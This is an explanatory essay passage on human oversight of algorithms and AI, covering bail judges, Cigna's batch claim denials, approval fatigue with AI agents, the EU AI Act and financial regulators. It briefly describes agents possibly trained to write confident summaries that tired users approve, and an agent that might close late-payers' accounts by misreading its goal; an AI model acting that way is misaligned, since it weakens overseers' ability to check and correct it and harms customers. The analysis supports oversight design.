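The main difference seems to be how judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as addiction treatment or counselling. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and relied more on monetary bail, which keeps low-risk defendants in jail if they can't pay.

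The weaker judges also relied too much on weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on stronger ones. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Their accuracy did not improve, because one defendant's crime is of almost no use in predicting what the next defendant will do.

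These explanations are less certain than the 90 per cent figure, because the researchers didn't assign judges to use different information. The outcome measure is also limited, because an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime and police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. But results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so differences in policing are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

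A judge may also worry more about releasing a dangerous defendant than about jailing a harmless one, because the public may blame the judge for a violent crime but will hardly notice a harmless person who stayed in jail. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that this happened because judges risk less blame for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation. The JRC's participants faced no such blame, which may be one reason they found the advice so easy to ignore.

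### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had good reason to disregard their screening algorithm, because some of its information was wrong. The county used it to help staff decide which reports about children needed a closer look. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study by researchers who worked with the county's Department of Human Services, examined what happened when the system miscalculated inputs about families' previous involvement with child welfare.

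According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff had enough autonomy to look up and consider the correct information in the county's data systems. They could therefore make better-informed decisions than with the faulty scores alone. If the system had screened reports by itself, nobody would have checked its inputs against the records before the decision took effect.

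Suppose the score treated a family as new to the county when its file showed three earlier reports. A worker who opened the file could see the reports and set the score aside. She would need only access to the file, time to read it and permission to disagree with the score, even if she did not understand how the algorithm worked and was no better than it at predicting abuse.

An error like this is relatively easy to catch because the correct information exists elsewhere. If the records had been accurate but the algorithm had given too much weight to poverty, the worker would have found nothing in the file to contradict the score. The summary also distinguishes between errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Access to the records helps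 with errors of commission, but it helps with errors of omission only if staff open files that the system has rated as safe.

The Allegheny case is consistent with the findings on bail judges, because the county's staff could correct wrong facts, whereas most of the judges replaced a reasonable prediction with a worse one. A worker with full access to the records could still reject a correct score because a family seems respectable.

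### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied gender fairness at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, where recruiters could check a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it. The study compared three kinds of list: the AI's own recommendations, lists by recruiters who skipped them, and lists by recruiters who checked them and then added candidates through their own searches. It also examined the checking and the later searching separately, which can help show at which step any unfairness enters.

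Jobindex's recruiters had more freedom than the professionals in the JRC's experiment, who had to choose one of two people. If the system recommended too few suitable women, a recruiter could look for more. This may be a better use of human judgment than accepting or rejecting its recommendations.

But the recruiters chose when to check the recommendations. Those who did may have been more careful or had a more balanced pool of candidates, so the AI may not be the cause of any difference between their lists and other recruiters' lists. The study also measured fairness by gender, so it doesn't show whether the same process treats older or foreign applicants fairly.

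Checking a list of candidates also differs from checking a written assessment by a language model. A recruiter who reads that an applicant "led a team of twelve" has to notice the claim and check it against the applicant's CV. The invented studies that nearly misled the Mayo Clinic cardiologist show how convincing such text can be. Neither Jobindex's lists nor the JRC's grades tested whether professionals can reliably check such text.

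### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the system lacks or has wrong. Allegheny's staff had the correct records, and the better judges seem to have made good use of what they knew about defendants' health and finances. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

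The JRC's participants had almost no such advantage, because the researchers deliberately gave them and the AI the same facts. Interviewees said they would normally want a CV as well. When participants disagreed with the AI, they were either interpreting the facts differently or following a preference. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people's biases survive a fair system, but it does not measure well how much a good recruiter can add.

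Extra information can also make decisions worse. The weaker judges had the same information as the better ones, but used it to put more weight on race and on memorable cases. Reviewers who get more information therefore also need help separating useful facts from distractions. The JRC's participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Bail judges have little chance to improve if they never learn how their overrides compare with the algorithm's recommendations.

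Reviewers also need a clear objective. Bail judges had one legal objective, so researchers could say whether an override served it. A recruiter may have to weigh expected performance against equal treatment, and will probably favour whichever the employer rewards. An employer that wants recruiters to reject discriminatory advice should say so explicitly and not judge them only by how quickly they fill vacancies.

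For the invented benefits office, these findings support letting caseworkers move an application up the queue when its documents contradict the tool's summary, as the cleaner's payslips did. They give less support to moving it because the applicant seems deserving. The office could require a short written reason for each change and have someone review a sample of them. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend examining overrides for bias and testing the fairness of final decisions as well as that of the AI.

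The office could also assign files to caseworkers at random to compare their decisions more fairly. It might find that a few caseworkers make most of the useful corrections. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on discretion suits everyone, since the best judges improve on the algorithm while most would do better to follow it. An institution could give more freedom to people with a proven record, but it would need many decisions and reliable outcomes to identify them. It would also have to justify making an applicant's chance of a correction depend on which caseworker handles the file.

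Laboratory experiments can't yet show how people would behave under such rules. The professionals in the JRC's experiment made 12 choices for a few euros and never learned how well they had done. Over months of real work, a recruiter might learn where the system is weak, or might stop checking it because it is usually right. She would also have a manager, colleagues and rejected applicants who might complain. Any of these could make her more willing than the professionals in the experiment to follow the advice, or more careful about overruling it.

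## Approval at high volume: insurance claims and AI agents

Reviewers can correct a system's mistake only if they have time to look at the case. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. People who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, have a similar problem when the agent keeps asking for permission. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, since nothing takes effect until a person approves it.

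### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A team led by Alan Muney had created it more than a decade earlier. The team listed certain tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them. Software compared the codes on a doctor's bill with this list. It paid the claim if they matched and otherwise sent the claim to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, to deny.

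PxDx was a rule-based system that applied a list people had written, and there is no sign that it used machine learning. The case matters for AI oversight because of how doctors handled the system's output. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took about 10 seconds to sign 50.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, those denials took all the doctors combined about 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

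One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor apparently consulted the records and still applied the rule mechanically, so more time for review would not have been enough on its own.

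Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews short. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it before a medical director reviewed it. Paying a small bill was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

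Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could reveal only a small part of the system's mistakes. ProPublica reported that, after the investigation, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company and cited an overturn rate of about 80 per cent for denials. That rate was for requests to approve treatment in advance, so it isn't an error rate for PxDx, which reviews bills after treatment.

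### Cigna's reply

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". PxDx is not AI in the modern sense, but a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

Cigna also said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials are less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. These figures don't contradict the reported 1.2 seconds, because no doctor had to see the 94 per cent and the dispute is about the other 6 per cent. If the 300,000 denials made up that 6 per cent, PxDx checked about five million claims in two months.

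Cigna's better argument is that a PxDx denial often does little damage. The patient has already been treated, and a doctor in its network should not bill the patient for a claim that PxDx rejects. The doctor can also correct the code and resubmit the claim. For many people, a wrong denial may therefore mean some paperwork at the doctor's office, though van Terheyden received a bill.

Cigna disputes that its doctors approved denials without looking at the claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said each mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time. A doctor could still sign sixty batches in a day under that limit.

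### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even be said to oversee the algorithm.

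At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that the doctors had worked this way. He dismissed much of the case because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and because three of the six had never had a claim go through PxDx. Cigna presented evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to those three. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whom the case is named after. Patients evidently find it hard to tell which process Cigna used to deny their claims.

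In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures but admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

Two of the original plaintiffs remain. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, lawyers for both sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to approve a class action and 17 May 2027 for final motions. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also giving evidence in a second PxDx class action, in Connecticut. The doctors' actual working methods should become clearer if either case reaches trial.

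### What California's rule leaves open

The patients also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which says that only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The rule does not stop an insurer from letting software approve requests.

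The California subsection governs who decides, much as the EU's AI Act requires competent overseers. But the subsection sets no minimum time for a decision, does not list any records the professional must open, and does not require proof that a review took place. An insurer could employ well-qualified doctors and still give them too little time to apply their expertise.

Other rules fill part of this gap. The patients cited another part of the same section, which they said requires insurers to give true and correct reasons for a denial. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that state regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and that he could hardly imagine a review lasting seconds meeting that standard. Drozd's ruling suggests that 1.2 seconds is too short to satisfy the subsection as well, but he set no threshold, so an insurer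 that allowed 30 seconds would not know from his order whether it complied.

The judge also concluded that federal law on employee benefits does not override the California rule, partly because the rule changes what insurers can sell. Under the rule, Californians can't accept a lower premium in exchange for letting something other than a licensed professional decide what is medically necessary.

### How many reviewers 3,000 cases need

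An institution can check in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Suppose it receives 3,000 cases a day and wants to spend five minutes on each. That takes 250 hours a day, so if each reviewer has seven working hours, it needs about 36 reviewers. With fewer, they would have less than five minutes per case.

| Reviewers | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 36 | 5 minutes |
| 18 | 2 minutes 31 seconds |
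| 9 | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| 4 | 34 seconds |
| 1 | 8 seconds |

A reviewer might notice a mistyped code in 34 seconds but could not read much of a medical record. Five minutes per case is an assumption, and a difficult case could take an hour. The table also leaves out breaks, training and conversations with the patient's doctor, so a real office would need more staff.

The figures are close to Cigna's. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months averaged roughly 3,000 denials per working day. A doctor who did nothing else would have had about eight seconds for each. At 1.2 seconds each, a day's denials would have taken about an hour.

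Cigna had options between a review costing hundreds of dollars and a signature taking about a second, and a short but real review might have been affordable. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour (an assumed figure), five minutes costs about $17, far less than the $135 Cigna expected to save on each nerve test it refused. Reviewing all 3,000 cases would cost about $50,000 a day, against savings of about $405,000 if every denial stood and saved as much as a refused nerve test. The savings would shrink if reviewers overturned many denials, and nurses and administration would add to the cost.

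### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent can generate a comparable queue for one person. Suppose a software developer uses an agent that asks permission for 240 actions a day, such as changing a file or running a command. Reviewing the requests would take 40 minutes at ten seconds each, but a whole eight-hour day at two minutes each, in which case the agent would save the developer little or no time.

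In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The user has to pursue a goal, judge each step, foresee its consequences and remember what the agent has already done, while the agent produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts. One study they cite found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

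An agent's actions are harder to review than insurance claims in one respect, because their effects can depend on earlier steps. A reviewer could judge each of Cigna's claims alone, but an agent's request to delete a folder may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent did twenty steps before. The damage can also be harder to undo, since a doctor's office can resubmit a claim but nobody can recall private data that an agent has made public.

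Mitchell and colleagues also expect oversight to get worse over time. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices, and so the less prepared the operator is to take over in an emergency. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train agents partly on whether users approve the agents' work. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less likely to check.

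The argument is plausible, but some of its evidence is indirect. Research on older kinds of automation, users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI do not measure how many dangerous actions people approve. The feedback loop is a prediction, and the paper does not show it happening in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to expect agents to demand more attention, but experienced users may still learn which requests to check more closely.

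Agent developers have the records to test this, because their software can log each approval, interruption and switch to automatic approval. Mitchell and colleagues do not report how often users do any of these things, but they cite Anthropic's announcement of an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, which the company calls "a safer way to skip permissions". Anthropic presumably recognises that many users don't want to answer every request. The rates alone would be hard to interpret, since someone may turn on automatic approval because the agent has worked well for weeks or because the prompts are annoying. They would be more useful if developers also reported what the agent did wrong afterwards.

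### What it costs to review less

An institution that can't afford 36 reviewers could check only the consequential cases, check those plus a sample of the others, limit the volume, or have people monitor the system as a whole. The table applies these options to the same 3,000 daily cases at the same five minutes per review. The 10 per cent, the 5 per cent and the two monitors are illustrative assumptions.

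| Arrangement | Cases a person checks | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 3,000 | 250 |
| Review the most consequential 10 per cent | 300 | 25 |
| Do that and sample 5 per cent of the rest | 435 | 36 |
| Accept only what four reviewers can handle | 336 | 28 |
| Have two people monitor overall results | None routinely | 14 |

Reviewing only consequential cases saves nine tenths of the work, but someone has to decide beforehand which cases are consequential. Cigna chose inexpensive procedures for PxDx, so sorting claims by price would have sent almost none of them to a doctor, even though $350 is a lot of money for some patients. An AI agent's actions are easier to sort. A developer can let the agent read files freely but require approval before it deletes data, spends money or contacts anyone, which is roughly how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works. Several steps that each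 look harmless can still add up to something harmful.

Sampling helps find recurring errors. If 2 per cent of the 2,700 less consequential cases are wrong, 54 people a day get a wrong result, and a 5 per cent sample will include about three of them. Over a few weeks, that could be enough to identify a bad rule. The other 51 people benefit only if the institution goes back and corrects their cases too. Sampling an agent's past actions has the same limit, and it is little help if the mistake was a payment that nobody can recover.

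Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing agents' work in batches. The agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. Unlike Cigna's batches, which put unrelated patients under one signature, these contain related changes, so a developer who sees forty of them side by side can judge whether they make sense as a whole. However, if the agent misunderstood the task at the start, the whole batch may be wasted.

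Limiting the volume protects the time for each review, but it causes delays or costs money. With four reviewers, 2,664 of the 3,000 cases would have to wait, and the backlog would grow every day. An insurer could pay those claims instead, but at $135 each that would cost about $360,000 a day, far more than hiring the missing reviewers at the assumed wage. Users of agents would have to run fewer of them or let them work more slowly, losing some of the speed that made them attractive. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and sharing long tasks among several people, both of which need more staff.

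Moving people to monitoring takes the fewest hours, but errors can take effect before anyone corrects them. Mitchell and colleagues propose having monitors regularly work without AI to maintain their skills, and planting errors to check whether they are still paying attention. An institution has to add the time this takes to the 14 hours in the table.

California's rule excludes some of these options for denials. An insurer can't deny care on medical grounds and have a doctor check only a sample, because a qualified professional has to make each decision. It could still let software approve most requests and reserve its doctors' time for possible denials. The insurer would pay for any unnecessary tests the software approved, but a person would review the decisions that could deny a patient care.

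Whichever option an institution chooses, reviewers also need a reason to spend their time checking carefully. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and separating the people who approve an output from those who benefit from it. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, though the company says they had no incentive to deny claims. An AI agent's user is usually the person who wants the task finished, so to separate the two roles, an organisation would have to pay a second person to approve the riskiest actions.

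## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act covers more than California's rule on insurance denials, which specifies which professional must decide. The Act also places duties on companies that build high-risk systems, including tools for hiring, lending, policing and public benefits.

The Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. It does not generally require a human in the loop, and a supervisor on the loop may be enough if she can notice a problem and step in.

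### What providers and deployers must do

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | The deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

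Under Article 14, the provider has to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of the invented benefits tool could design it to show the cleaner's payslips next to her rank, and could instruct the office to check the bottom of the queue every week.

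The office would then have its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the tool, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. But deployers can still decide how to organise their own staff, and the Act sets no minimum number of overseers or minutes per case.

The benefits office could not easily avoid these duties by arguing that caseworkers decide every claim. Under the Act, tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Ranking claimants by their circumstances probably counts as profiling.

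As a public body, the office must also complete the Article 27 assessment. The assessment describes how and how often the office will use the tool, who could be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what the office will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness have the same duty, as do insurers that use it to price life and health cover. All three must send the results to a supervisory authority, but don't need its approval to go ahead.

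### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

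Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent of false matches. But a close lookalike could fool both, in which case the second check adds little. The rule also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, the pair will reject almost 10 per cent.

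The EDPS describes two ways of organising such a check. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each decides without knowing the other's answer, which reduces the first person's influence on the second. A parallel check therefore seems closer to the purpose of requiring the two people to check "separately", although the Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

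The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Police still can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but one person's confirmation could be enough.

### Later dates and no pass mark

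These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and the second is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

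None of the three articles contains a measurable test of whether oversight works. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but nobody has to state what share of the system's errors the overseers catch. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It does not explicitly require these tests to include human overseers, though a careful provider could include them.

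Technical standards could fill this gap. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the Act's requirements, including human oversight. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the requirements, including Article 14. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the standards were late and the guidelines were unfinished, so providers had no agreed measure of effective oversight. Two months earlier, the EDPS had called for standardised metrics to show whether human involvement detects and corrects errors.

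### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS's 2025 paper also lists twelve mistaken assumptions that institutions make about human oversight, with an example of each. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and systems interact, and three concern people's behaviour.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| The system will face only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and its driver died |
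| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system's suggestions were wrong |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's predictions of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that England's exam regulator used for grades in 2020 |
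| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the plane's nose down |
| Overseers have the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads and unclear guidance, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
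| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe cancer treatments recommended by IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in how to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| Overseers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television on her phone when it killed a pedestrian |
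| Overseers have fitting intentions | Staff on Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme, processed notices without proper review because of volume targets |

The evidence for these examples varies in quality. The antidepressant finding comes from a controlled experiment with 220 clinicians, but the paper's source for the Watson example is a blog post. The EDPS chose the accidents because they illustrate its points, so they don't show how often oversight fails.

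Several of these failures were due more to management than to the overseers. A Polish adviser might have known which classification was wrong but been unable to change it because her manager had forbidden overrides. The Robodebt staff had the formal power to intervene, but their targets rewarded speed. Article 26 addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers have authority and support as well as training. But an institution could grant authority in a job description and then discourage people from using it.

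### What the Supervisor recommends

Many of the EDPS's recommendations concern working conditions, such as secure jobs and enough time for each review. If something goes wrong, the institution should investigate the alerts, procedures and staffing before it blames the person on duty.

Time pressure also affects how people approach the task. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer science and psychology experts to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve the design of oversight screens and don't show which approach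 catches more errors. But they suggest that overseers need to know where a system is weak, as well as have the right to overrule it.

The EDPS recommends showing overseers real examples of system failures during training, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Where time allows, people can record their own judgment before they see the system's. The EDPS also suggests occasional simulated problems to keep people alert. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images, then showing screeners whether they caught them.

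The paper is more cautious about explanations, which can help people question a system but can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as they did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. For high-stakes decisions, many scholars prefer models simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An overseer can check such a model's reasoning directly instead of relying on a separate explanation.

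For the institution as a whole, the EDPS recommends outside audits and feedback from the people affected. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or make mistakes. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its overseers, share decisions among several people and publish the results of tests of the oversight. People harmed by a decision could challenge it in court.

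This approach is weaker if everyone in the organisation shares the same bias. Some of the professionals in the JRC's experiment said they would put their employer's interests first. If an overseer does this, replacing them with a colleague who follows the same company policy would change little.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. The policies took three main approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, emphasising that officials may depart from its advice, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement.

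The first approach is easy to evade, because an agency can add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The other two approaches require more of people, and Green argues that people often can't meet those requirements. They accept wrong recommendations, reject right ones and introduce their own biases. The safeguard these policies are meant to provide may therefore not exist. An agency can still cite it to justify adopting a flawed or controversial system, and if the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to correct it.

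Green's alternative has two stages. First, an agency must show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Second, the public reviews this justification, and the agency can adopt the system only if it gets democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test whether caseworkers notice claims like the cleaner's before it started ranking anyone.

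More recent evidence suggests that the first part of Green's argument is too pessimistic as a general rule. About a tenth of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied improved on their algorithm, and the Swedish breast-screening trial found that one combination of radiologists and AI worked well. But this variation strengthens his case for testing, since an institution can't assume that its own staff will do as well.

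His claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without it. Some might have abandoned the system, while others might have used it with no human check. His remedy would also take time and expertise, and an inadequate test could lead a public body to approve a poor system.

The AI Act adopts only part of Green's approach. In the Article 27 assessment, a deployer must describe its oversight arrangements before first use, but doesn't have to show that they work or get public approval. The Act does ban some uses outright, including most AI that infers people's emotions at work. The EDPS is closer to Green, arguing that human oversight alone can't fix an inherently flawed system and suggesting public evaluation and approval before deployment.

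### A person who can answer for the decision

Green judges overseers mainly by whether they improve decisions, but there are other reasons to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price include accountability and respect for people's dignity among the roles a human can play.

Suppose a cleaner tells a caseworker that she has two employers. An automated tool may have no way to consider the second job, but the caseworker can look at both payslips, change the result and give a reason. If he refuses, a court or a manager can ask him to justify the refusal. When an organisation makes certain decisions solely by automated means, EU data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in some high-risk decisions.

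This is a good reply to Green, because an overseer who is mediocre at spotting errors can still listen to someone who has found one. But it mainly supports appeals, which don't require anyone to have approved every case beforehand. A check in advance matters more where an appeal would come too late, as with a wrongful arrest. Appeals also depend on people knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to object, and Cigna expected few patients to appeal.

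Having someone responsible for a decision is valuable only if that person could have decided differently. Otherwise the overseer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. A caseworker with thirty files a day should answer for ignoring the cleaner's payslips if he had time to read them; otherwise the manager who set the target should.

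### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial officials also want to place more responsibility higher up. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. The FSB coordinates the work of financial authorities from major economies.

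Banks and insurers had raised similar doubts at meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. The firms had an interest in avoiding slow manual checks, but their practical concern is reasonable, because an agent can take hundreds of steps to complete one task.

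In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FSB treated human approval of every decision as one option among several, suitable when accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. It considered real-time human monitoring of AI agents impractical as their use grows, and accepted that other AI systems might do some of the monitoring. The institution and the individuals in charge would still be accountable.

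The draft also asked institutions to check whether their overseers are effective. It recommended that they investigate overseers who approve everything without changes, investigate patterns of overrides that suggest the system is pursuing the wrong aims, and reward the quality of reviews. These recommendations address the problem behind Robodebt more directly than Article 14 does, although the section on human oversight sets no minimum standard for an overseer's performance.

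The final guidance, published on 15 October, puts more emphasis on human approval of agents' actions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce late payments might start closing the accounts of customers who pay late, which a human employee would probably know not to do.

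Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also expects human oversight of AI systems and wants senior managers to be personally responsible for them, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The European Banking Authority (EBA) has been meeting national regulators to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI. The EBA's concerns extend to repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

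In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people still made and carried out. The figure covers only firms that took part and may not hold for the whole sector.

Making executives accountable gives them a reason to hire enough reviewers and withdraw a bad system. But an executive is unlikely to notice one wrongly refused loan, and a later penalty may not help the applicant. From December 2027, an EU lender that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness won't be able to rely on executive accountability alone, because Article 26 will require it to assign competent people to oversee the system. The lender can fulfil its separate monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to financial institutions.

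### The European ethics group's advice

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends letting lower-risk uses develop faster while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

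Reversibility is a useful criterion alongside the Act's list of high-risk uses, because a system outside the list, such as an agent that sends emails, can still do irreversible damage.

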